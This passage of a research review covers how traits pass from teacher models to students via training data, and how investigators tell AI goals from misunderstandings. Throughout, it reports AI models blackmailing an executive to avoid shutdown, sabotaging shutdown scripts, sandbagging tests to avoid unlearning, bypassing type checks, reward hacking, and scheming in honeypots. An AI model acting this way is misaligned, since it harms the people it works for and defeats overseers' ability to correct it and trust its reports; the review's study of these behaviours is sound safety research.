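| None (prompts dropped) | Trait appears | Trait absent |
| Olmo's | Trait absent | Trait absent |

Swapping the subset's answers can remove the trait even when dropping the prompts has almost no effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of Gemini's date-related answers adds 1 to the model's tendency to doubt the date, each of its 9,266 other answers adds 0.1, and each of Olmo's date-related answers subtracts 1. The model expresses doubt if the total is above 500.

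Gemini's answers total 734 + 927 = 1,661. Dropping the date-related prompts leaves 927, which is still enough, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's gives 927 − 734 = 193, which is not. Gemini's date-related answers, which total 734, are also enough on their own. The two sets of Gemini's answers are therefore redundant causes, which make single ablations misleading.

The traits survive when the subsets are removed, so Google DeepMind goes too far in calling the subsets necessary for the traits as well as sufficient. Swapping out Gemini's answers also teaches the model to behave differently on the same prompts, so it could in principle suppress a trait that came from somewhere else. The evidence linking the trait to the subset is in the top right cell of the table, where Gemini's answers to a small part of the data produced the trait on their own.

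Swapping still has advantages over deletion. It keeps the prompts the same, so researchers can replace any number of answers without shrinking the dataset to a size the model might overfit. It also changes training more, which makes an effect easier to detect. The team compares this choice to using resample ablation instead of zero ablation inside a model.

The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that its role-play answers pass this readiness on. This doesn't settle whether such a model has any motive of its own. Blackmail also seems to have many possible sources, since almost every subset the researchers tried affected it. Even 89 prompts from a safety dataset that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer, less than 1% of the total, had an effect. None of the other subsets affected date confusion by more than the subset's size would predict.

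The researchers call these results preliminary. They do not know what in Gemini's remaining answers makes date confusion persist after filtering, and mild examples and an inferred persona are both still possible explanations. They find it encouraging that, if developers can train good behaviour into a teacher, later models should be able to inherit that too.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that was not a plain list in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that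 GPT-4.1 students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

Misalignment spread in the same way even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither AI classifiers nor the researchers reading the data reliably detected the hidden trait, so a content filter would have found nothing to remove.

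The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let *t* be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher. If *t* is small, it changes the model's outputs on a given set of inputs by about *Jt*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each weight. Now train a student, which begins at the same starting point, to match the teacher's outputs. With squared error and a learning rate *η*, one small step changes its weights by:

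*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jt*

The dot product of *s* and *t* is *η*|*Jt*|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ, whatever the inputs were about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single small step, so it can't be used to predict how much of a trait will transfer in ordinary training.

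Google DeepMind considers its results evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. The team also notes that students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, whereas simple copying should not weaken one trait and strengthen another.

Later work has weakened the assumption that subliminal learning needs shared starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately, mostly in models with 160 million weights. When the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed,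 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between unrelated models is possible but usually very weak, at least for lists of numbers. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, teachers from the same pretrained model as the student had no consistent advantage.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable component to frozen weights. Transfer was strongest when this component was intermediate in size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training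 all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA.

Different starting weights therefore make subliminal learning a less likely explanation for Gemini's traits, but don't rule it out. The subsets provide better evidence. If the signal did not depend on the answers' content, any 734 of Gemini's answers should have caused as much date confusion as the date-related ones. But in the random mixtures, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers, so a random 7% of them should produce only a little.

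Filtering could also create a signal through the prompts it leaves in the data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of a biased teacher's outputs in three settings, leaving examples for 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 prompts. Even if every remaining example was harmless, the selection of prompts might still have reflected the bias. The evidence that this happened is weak. Students tended to show more of the trait when fewer prompts survived, but the pattern was not statistically significant, and transfer also continued in larger models where the filter kept most of the data.

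### Trait inheritance in open models

An independent researcher has reproduced much of the Gemini study with openly available models, using 20,000 prompts and teacher and student models from different families. Google's Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in one version of the scenario. The researcher trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's answers, then tried dropping the 844 prompts related to role-play. The researcher also tried keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails.

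| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts dropped | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers replaced with Qwen's | 8.7% |

Once again, deleting the prompts had no effect, but replacing the answers removed most of the increase. A student model does not always inherit the trait, however. When the student was a pretrained Qwen model, the blackmail rate stayed at 0 to 1%.

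The replication also tested two of the explanations more directly. Gemma 3 27B is prone to distress, and a pretrained Qwen model trained on its answers inherited some of that tendency. When a filter removed every answer with even slight negative emotion, about 1,000 in all, the Qwen model's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10. Combining several passes of the filter removed nearly twice as many answers, most of them borderline, but the score was still 0.63. If mild examples were the main cause, the extra filtering should have lowered the score more. Both scores were higher than that of a student trained on a Llama model's answers.

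The researcher then removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as distressed. In this case at least, the student had not inherited the trait by concluding that it was Gemma and recalling what Gemma is like.

The clearest failure of filtering involved censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of a set of documented facts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Training a small Llama model on Qwen's answers raised its denial rate from 1% to about 35%. Filtering could hardly have helped, because a classifier found only four answers on such subjects among the 20,000 used for training. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model reduced the rate to about 5%. Date confusion has not been replicated, because the researcher's test did not detect it even in Gemini models.

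### When filtering does no better than chance

Researchers can choose which subset to test by using training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. It usually does this by predicting how the model would behave if it had been trained without that example. Researchers can check the estimates by retraining without the highest-ranked examples and comparing the result with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

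Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested filtering on seven behaviours in a reduced version of Olmo 3's SFT, with about 25,000 examples. The behaviours included using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with an AI judge, a probe, a comparison of activations and a gradient-based method. Removing the top 10% or 25% was generally no better than removing random examples, except for refusal of harmful requests.

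Removing the 10% of training examples that ranked highest did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned both feelings or concerns and the word "valid". Deleting all bold formatting from the training data also did not reduce the proportion of answers that used bold.

To check that the ranking methods worked, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. This made the model misaligned in 18.72% of its answers. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

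| Method of choosing examples | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The methods can therefore find a concentrated source when there is one, but most of the seven behaviours may not have one. When the researchers trained the model only on coding problems, the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides still appeared. Their best guess is that the model had already learned an assistant character before SFT, from data that included instructions and worked reasoning, and that almost any SFT brings out that character and its habits. Refusal, by contrast, did not appear after training on code alone, but it did when the researchers added the examples their methods had ranked highest for it.

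Part of the measured effect of SFT may simply come from the model learning to answer as a chatbot. Before SFT, it gave a usable answer as an assistant only 14.5% of the time, so it had few chances to show the behaviours. The experiments also used LoRA training on a small sample of the data, and the full training process might teach some of these behaviours more directly.

### A harmful behaviour that filtering reduced

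Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a case in which filtering worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but began to comply after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. It complied only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

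To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. They computed the average activation *h* for each answer, using the model from before DPO, and defined two vectors:

*v* = average of *h*(answer after DPO) − *h*(answer before DPO)

*d* = *h*(accepted answer) − *h*(rejected answer)

The vector *v* represents how the behaviour changed, and each training pair has its own vector *d*. A high cosine similarity between *v* and *d* means that the pair pushes the model in the direction it moved. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These requests often included detailed instructions on tone and format.

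Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful compliance by 63%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Twenty models had written the training answers, and removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful compliance by 84%.

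Once the researchers had built the probe, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. The other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but the probe achieved the largest reduction overall.

Filtering probably worked here because the training pairs taught the behaviour explicitly. Thousands of them rewarded the model for complying with requests it had been refusing. Refusal was also the exception in Rosser and Lee's experiments, which suggests that filtering works best on behaviour learned from recognisable examples and worst on habits that come with a character the model already has. Even so, more than a third of the harmful compliance remained after filtering, and reversing the labels worked better than deleting the pairs.

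### Correct answers that taught cheating

Filters usually check what an answer does, but a model can still learn an unwanted trait from the reasoning that precedes a correct answer. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 study, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model meets a task's scoring criteria without doing the task properly. GPT-4o-mini wrote code for problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, it had to write an exception for the wrong case.

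A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required such exceptions, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, checking many of the 146 examples by hand as well as with an AI judge. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated more often than before training. Training on the same examples with the prompt left in place made it cheat less.

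The model seems to have learned much of the trait from the written reasoning. In half of the honest examples, the model mentioned the test cases; in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In some, it considered writing an exception and then decided against it. The model had focused on tests in response to an instruction in the system prompt. Because that prompt was removed for training, the model learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to. Inoculation prompting instead adds such a prompt for training.

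Subliminal learning could also have contributed, since the teacher and student were the same model. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often before training, cheated less. But in every case, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may still have contributed.

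The researchers reported that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. But the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, which probably weakened its effect, so the comparison is less striking than it sounds. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. They had not trained a model on the final code without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

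## Telling a persistent goal from a misunderstanding

Tracing a behaviour to the training data does not show whether the model knows that its developers object. This matters most when the model carries on after they have told it to stop, because it may be pursuing a goal despite the instruction or it may have misunderstood what they want.

### The argument from a simple fix

Suppose a company catches a coding model deleting the code that monitors it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, argue that the right response depends on why the model did it. If the model was only trying to make the program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive safeguards. The paper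 calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent.

Developers could use the same reasoning to test for a goal, by applying a simple fix and checking whether the behaviour continues. However, a confused model can also continue if the fix does not address its confusion. Singh explicitly told Gemini 3 Pro to use only one tool. When that tool was corrupted, the model broke the rule in a way that looked like deliberate deception. The violations stopped once Singh clarified what to do if the tool did not work. If a developer had only repeated the original rule more firmly, the violations might have continued, and the developer could have mistaken that for evidence of a goal.

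If a model keeps misbehaving after its instruction is corrected, that is weak evidence of a persistent goal unless researchers have confirmed that the model understood the correction. They could ask it, in a separate conversation, what the corrected instruction requires.

A goal can also lie dormant, so a behaviour that stops may return. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when prompts encouraged them to be goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal. The researchers supplied the hidden goal, but encouragement alone might bring out a tendency the model already has.

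A low rate of harmful actions may also mean that the model rarely reached the point of deciding. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could preserve only by doing harm. They split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

harmful-action rate = *r* × *p*

Here *r* is the share of runs in which the model either did the harm or refused, and *p* is the share of those runs in which it did the harm. The model did the harm in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated the conflict outright, but in only 2.8% when it had to discover the conflict by reading a mailbox. The 2.8% figure overstates the model's restraint, because 84% of the mailbox runs ended with neither harm nor refusal. For the mailbox runs, *r* was therefore about 0.16 and *p* about 0.18. The labels are imperfect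 (25 of 30 matched a human check), and the study covers only one model.

### How model forensics works

Singh and colleagues use the term model forensics for investigating why a model took a harmful action. Their paper *Model Incrimination* describes two steps, which they practised in six environments where models act on their own using software tools.

The investigators first read the model's written reasoning for hypotheses about what causes the behaviour. This reasoning may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour, so they don't treat it as proof. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts, change one feature of the prompt or environment, run the model many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change.

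Suppose a model still praises weak business plans after being instructed not to flatter, and its reasoning often mentions that the user sounds nervous. One hypothesis is that it misinterprets the instruction as not applying to people who need encouragement. If so, it should praise the same plans less when the user sounds confident, and stop when the instruction explicitly covers nervous users. If it praises nervous and confident users equally, the user's nervousness was probably not the reason.

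In this work, a motive is any simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. It need not resemble a human desire. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not have coherent motives. For example, one part of the model might produce a behaviour while another part represents that behaviour as wrong.

Changing a single feature is hard because the edit may remove only part of the intended feature or change something else as well. More than one motive can also be enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one may have little effect. In one of the team's environments, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors 65% of the time. Changing the country to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, which could be chance. But after the researchers had removed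 most of the model's other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

Singh and colleagues therefore advise investigators to change their view very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the test would have detected the motive. Because nobody knows the true motive, they rely on several lines of evidence with different flaws.

### Laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking

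The team used these methods to investigate Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers asked the model to add a type checker to a software library and commit the change. A type checker looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number. The library already contained many such errors, which blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate the prompt by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

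If the model was avoiding effort, it should use fewer workarounds when there is less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. If the model had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

These results fit laziness well, but a task with fewer errors is also easier to complete, so the model may have been avoiding work it expected to get wrong. Keeping the number of errors the same but making each one trivial to fix would help separate effort from difficulty.

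The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let the model choose the scope of a review of its work. A narrow review would miss the workaround, and a broad one would catch it. If Kimi were trying to hide its cheating, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors, but it did not.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the laziness is real but that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they say they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the review as a test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it, as many people are. The team defines misalignment as knowingly going against the user's wishes, so the lack of a cover-up doesn't rule it out. The third-person answers suggest that Kimi had the relevant knowledge, but not that it used that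 knowledge when it took the shortcut.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the mechanism, sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown.

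Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar environment to find out why. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately, so even looking around the file system first counted as a failure. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
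| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one was announced | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown only after the maths was finished | 100% |

In the failures in the second row, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. The model's reasoning always included finishing the task or saving its progress, and in 89% of these failures it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Its instructions were to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that would stop it finishing, with no indication of which mattered more.

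The third row is not decisive, for two reasons. The new prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, and a stronger command might work by overriding a wish to survive rather than by clearing up a misunderstanding. The last row is better evidence, because a model that wanted to survive would have the same reason to resist after finishing the maths, while a model that wanted to finish the maths would not. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

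Palisade had tried clarifying its own prompts and found that some resistance remained. Those prompts also worked less well when Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran them in their environment. They concluded that models are so sensitive to wording here that the environment provides little evidence for or against self-preservation. They still regard the behaviour as dangerous, because ambiguous instructions can lead a model to cause unintended harm.

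A critic in the discussion of their post argued that the distinction matters less than they think, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths has worked out that staying on helps it reach a goal, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Even if developers forbid shutdown resistance by name, they cannot list every other harmful action that might help a model reach its goal. One of the investigators replied that a goal from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries between conversations, because developers can add limits in plain language and give them priority. The experiments support this reply for shutdown, but only when the prompt explicitly mentioned shutdown.

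### One line in the blackmail prompt

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the original blackmail scenario, in which Claude controlled a company's email account. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that afternoon. It then threatened to reveal the affair. A model can inherit a readiness to blackmail through its training data, but that does not explain what the model is trying to achieve.

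In a version of this scenario, the prompt also included an instruction to analyse what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Singh and colleagues report that when Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Separately, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it then blackmailed anyone.

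The deleted line accounts for most of the blackmail in that setting, but it could have had this effect in at least two ways. The model may have inferred from the line what kind of story it was in, which would fit the explanation Kutasov and colleagues favour. Or the line may have activated the model's existing concern for its own goals. Deleting the line would lower the blackmail rate in either case. Replacing it with a request to analyse the company's interests would be more informative, because the model would still analyse its situation but without a hint about its own goals. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation.

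Explicit prohibitions have not eliminated blackmail either. *Blackmail at 8 billion parameters* reports that an instruction not to jeopardise human safety lowered the blackmail rate from 96% to 37% in Anthropic's tests, and from 28% to 15% in Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model. The remaining blackmail would suggest a goal if a simple instruction were always enough to correct a misunderstanding. But a model that thinks it is continuing a thriller may not take the instruction as a real rule, in which case the prohibition would not correct its misunderstanding.

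Anthropic also found that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement model would have shared their goals. Conflicting instructions explain those cases less easily than they explain the shutdown results. Anthropic suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

### When instructions do not work

Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats egregiously at puzzles, and Singh and colleagues found it very difficult to stop this with prompting. But the vast majority of the cheating disappeared when they made the model play against a human. This is evidence against the model being determined to win by any means, which a developer might have concluded after several firm instructions failed.

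A general drive to win should also have led the model to cheat against a person, so the result counts against that explanation. The model may treat a puzzle with no opponent as a problem to solve by any available means, and an instruction may change that view less than an opponent does. But cheating a person is also more obviously wrong and more likely to provoke a complaint, so the model may have had more reason to restrain itself. Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling the model that its human opponent would never see how it played.

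An instruction can also fail because the model disagrees with the developer about the facts. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often models stick to an earlier decision when a company's policy conflicts with it. They asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whether a platform should remove or allow various posts, first without a policy and then with a stricter or more permissive one. The override success rate is the share of decisions that change in the direction of the policy, and alignment inertia is the remaining share.

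Llama initially allowed some health claims. When it was then given a stricter policy that required removing anything without clear support from mainstream medicine, it changed only 10.2% of those decisions. It gave its answers an average probability of 82.8% when it kept the original decision. Barreto and colleagues take this high probability as evidence of a principled preference rather than indecision.

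Much of this inertia may be obedience to the stricter policy. Barreto and colleagues count every initially allowed claim as a conflict with that policy, but by their own labels the policy should still allow true claims. The table separates the claims by type.

| Health claims the model had allowed | Correct decision under the stricter policy | Llama changed to removal | Mistral changed to removal |
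|---|---|---|---|
| False | Remove | 17.2% | 82.9% |
| Partly true | Remove | 16.1% | 63.6% |
| True | Allow | 6.1% | 63.2% |

Llama was right to keep nearly all the true claims, and Mistral seemed more flexible partly because it removed many true claims that it should have kept. Llama also kept about 83% of the false claims, which is better evidence of resistance, but it may have believed them. If a model thinks a false claim has mainstream support, it will allow the claim, probably with confidence, while trying to follow the policy. Researchers could check this by separately asking the model whether each claim is true.

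The same problem affects the finding that fine-tuning can increase inertia. After Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a strict policy for hate speech, its override success rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. The rate hardly changed for hateful posts and stayed near 80% for offensive ones. It fell from 37.4% to 5.1% for posts that were neither, which the training data had labelled as allowed. So the fine-tuning may have worked, even though the measure counted the result as a failure.

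### Whether confusion is too easy a verdict

Critics of model forensics object that investigators can too easily conclude that a model was confused. Investigators who try enough edits can almost always find one that makes a behaviour disappear, and then describe whatever they edited as the source of the confusion.

Much of the dispute concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Singh and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 a maths test and a document saying that a model that scored above 50% would undergo unlearning instead of being deployed. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and its reasoning suggested that it often read the document as an instruction to underperform. The researchers then removed a confusing sentence about deployment, made the document longer and moved the consequences to a note, which said that the consequences still applied but that models were not supposed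 to see them. Sandbagging fell to 4.2%. The same approach lowered the rate in o3 from 31.6% to zero.

The investigators replied that an edit must remove a possible misunderstanding and change nothing else, so telling the model not to sandbag would not count. They also developed the edits on R1 and then applied them to o3 without further adjustment, which left little room to search for edits that gave the result they wanted. But the critic pointed to other experiments in which confusion did not seem to explain o3's sandbagging. The investigators conceded that their brief o3 result could mislead readers and that they should have discussed that evidence.

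A deceptive model would also benefit if researchers concluded that it was confused. Singh and colleagues expect a capable misaligned model to misbehave where it has plausible deniability, and its written reasoning could provide the excuse. In another of their cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt so that GPT-3.5 would get better at maths problems in general, but it often hard-coded the set of problems it had been given for checking its progress. It stopped when it had to state after each turn whether it was at risk of hard-coding. Singh and colleagues attribute the original behaviour to poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to put a statement on record.

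A model may also convince itself that the user wanted what it did. In a number-guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by reading the file that contained the answer. When researchers asked it about this afterwards, it defended its conduct as legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they asked about the same conduct in the third person. Researchers who read only the model's defence of its own actions would therefore have judged it too generously.

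The best reply is that a model pretending to misunderstand would have to keep up the pretence in situations it cannot foresee. It would have to misbehave whenever instructions were ambiguous and stop whenever they were clear, even when it had much to gain from misbehaving and thought nobody was watching. Singh and colleagues think a weaker investigator can learn a lot about a stronger model by testing it in many such situations, though they do not expect this to work on a superintelligence. *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments for the same reason. The reply is weaker if the model can recognise the tests.

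Researchers could also measure how often their verdicts are wrong. Singh and colleagues propose building pairs of models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and checking whether an investigation finds intent only in the first. In a rough version they tried, the deliberate model was repaying a friend but also had a secret task to send money to an almost identical email address. To create the mistaken model, they recorded an honest repayment and then changed one letter of the address throughout the record.

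Some persistent behaviours may come from neither a persistent goal nor a misunderstanding. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misalignment in current models to reinforcement learning that grades hard-to-check tasks badly, and so rewards work that only appears successful. It adds that character training and inoculation prompting have not overcome the problem in practice. A model trained this way might understand its instructions and have no long-term plan, yet still exaggerate what it has achieved, and clearer instructions would not remove the habit.

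### Whether activations can replace the experiments

If a tool could read a model's reasons from its activations, investigators would depend less on finding the right prompt edit. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools meant to do this. They used CHIVE, an automated system from Anthropic and its fellows programme that looks for unexpected behaviour and explains it by editing prompts.

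CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in them. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

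The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. In some conditions, Opus could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

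None of the tools helped Opus predict either model's behaviour better than it could by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight and found no improvement.

The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Some descriptions helped, such as one that mentioned a number "between min and max" in the randomNum case, but others were misleading and cancelled out the benefit.

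Karvonen and colleagues suggest that similar tools have done better on models with planted flaws because a planted flaw shows up as something absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. They also re-examined earlier successes with NLAs, including the discovery that badly translated training data made Claude answer in Russian. They found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

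The test is limited because most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the tools could only read activations. Changing activations would have come close to running the experiment itself. Investigators also often want to know other things, such as whether a model believed it had permission. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even a claim like this usually implies a prediction. Learning that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if it would have behaved differently without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

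Asking the model for its reasons may not give investigators special access to them either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and, using the same kind of data, each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the researchers found no evidence that either had private knowledge of its own reasons.

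## A complete investigation: the goblins in OpenAI's models

In April 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it had traced an odd habit through several generations of its models, which kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. A single mention was harmless, but the habit continued after the first attempts to stop it. OpenAI could examine evidence that outside researchers rarely see, including its users' conversations, the reward scores for each answer and the data it used to train later models.

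### From complaints to one personality

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation score or training metric had revealed the problem.

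The timing suggested that something in the new model was responsible, but didn't identify it. The rise might also have come from users asking about different things. A percentage increase also doesn't show how common a word is. An increase of 175% could take it from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt that asked for a playful, nerdy mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

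(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response, if each mention came from a separate response. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* says that the Nerdy personality "drove" two-thirds of the mentions, but the figure shows only that they appeared in Nerdy conversations. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, and a request for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins sometimes. The Nerdy prompt cannot explain all the mentions, because a third occurred without it.

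### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that reinforcement learning (RL) was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare answers from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

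Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, the result can't be explained by the reward simply favouring subjects where goblins come up naturally. The strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of datasets. If there were 21, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them, and a reward with no preference would reach 16 or more by chance about one time in 75. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the preference was.

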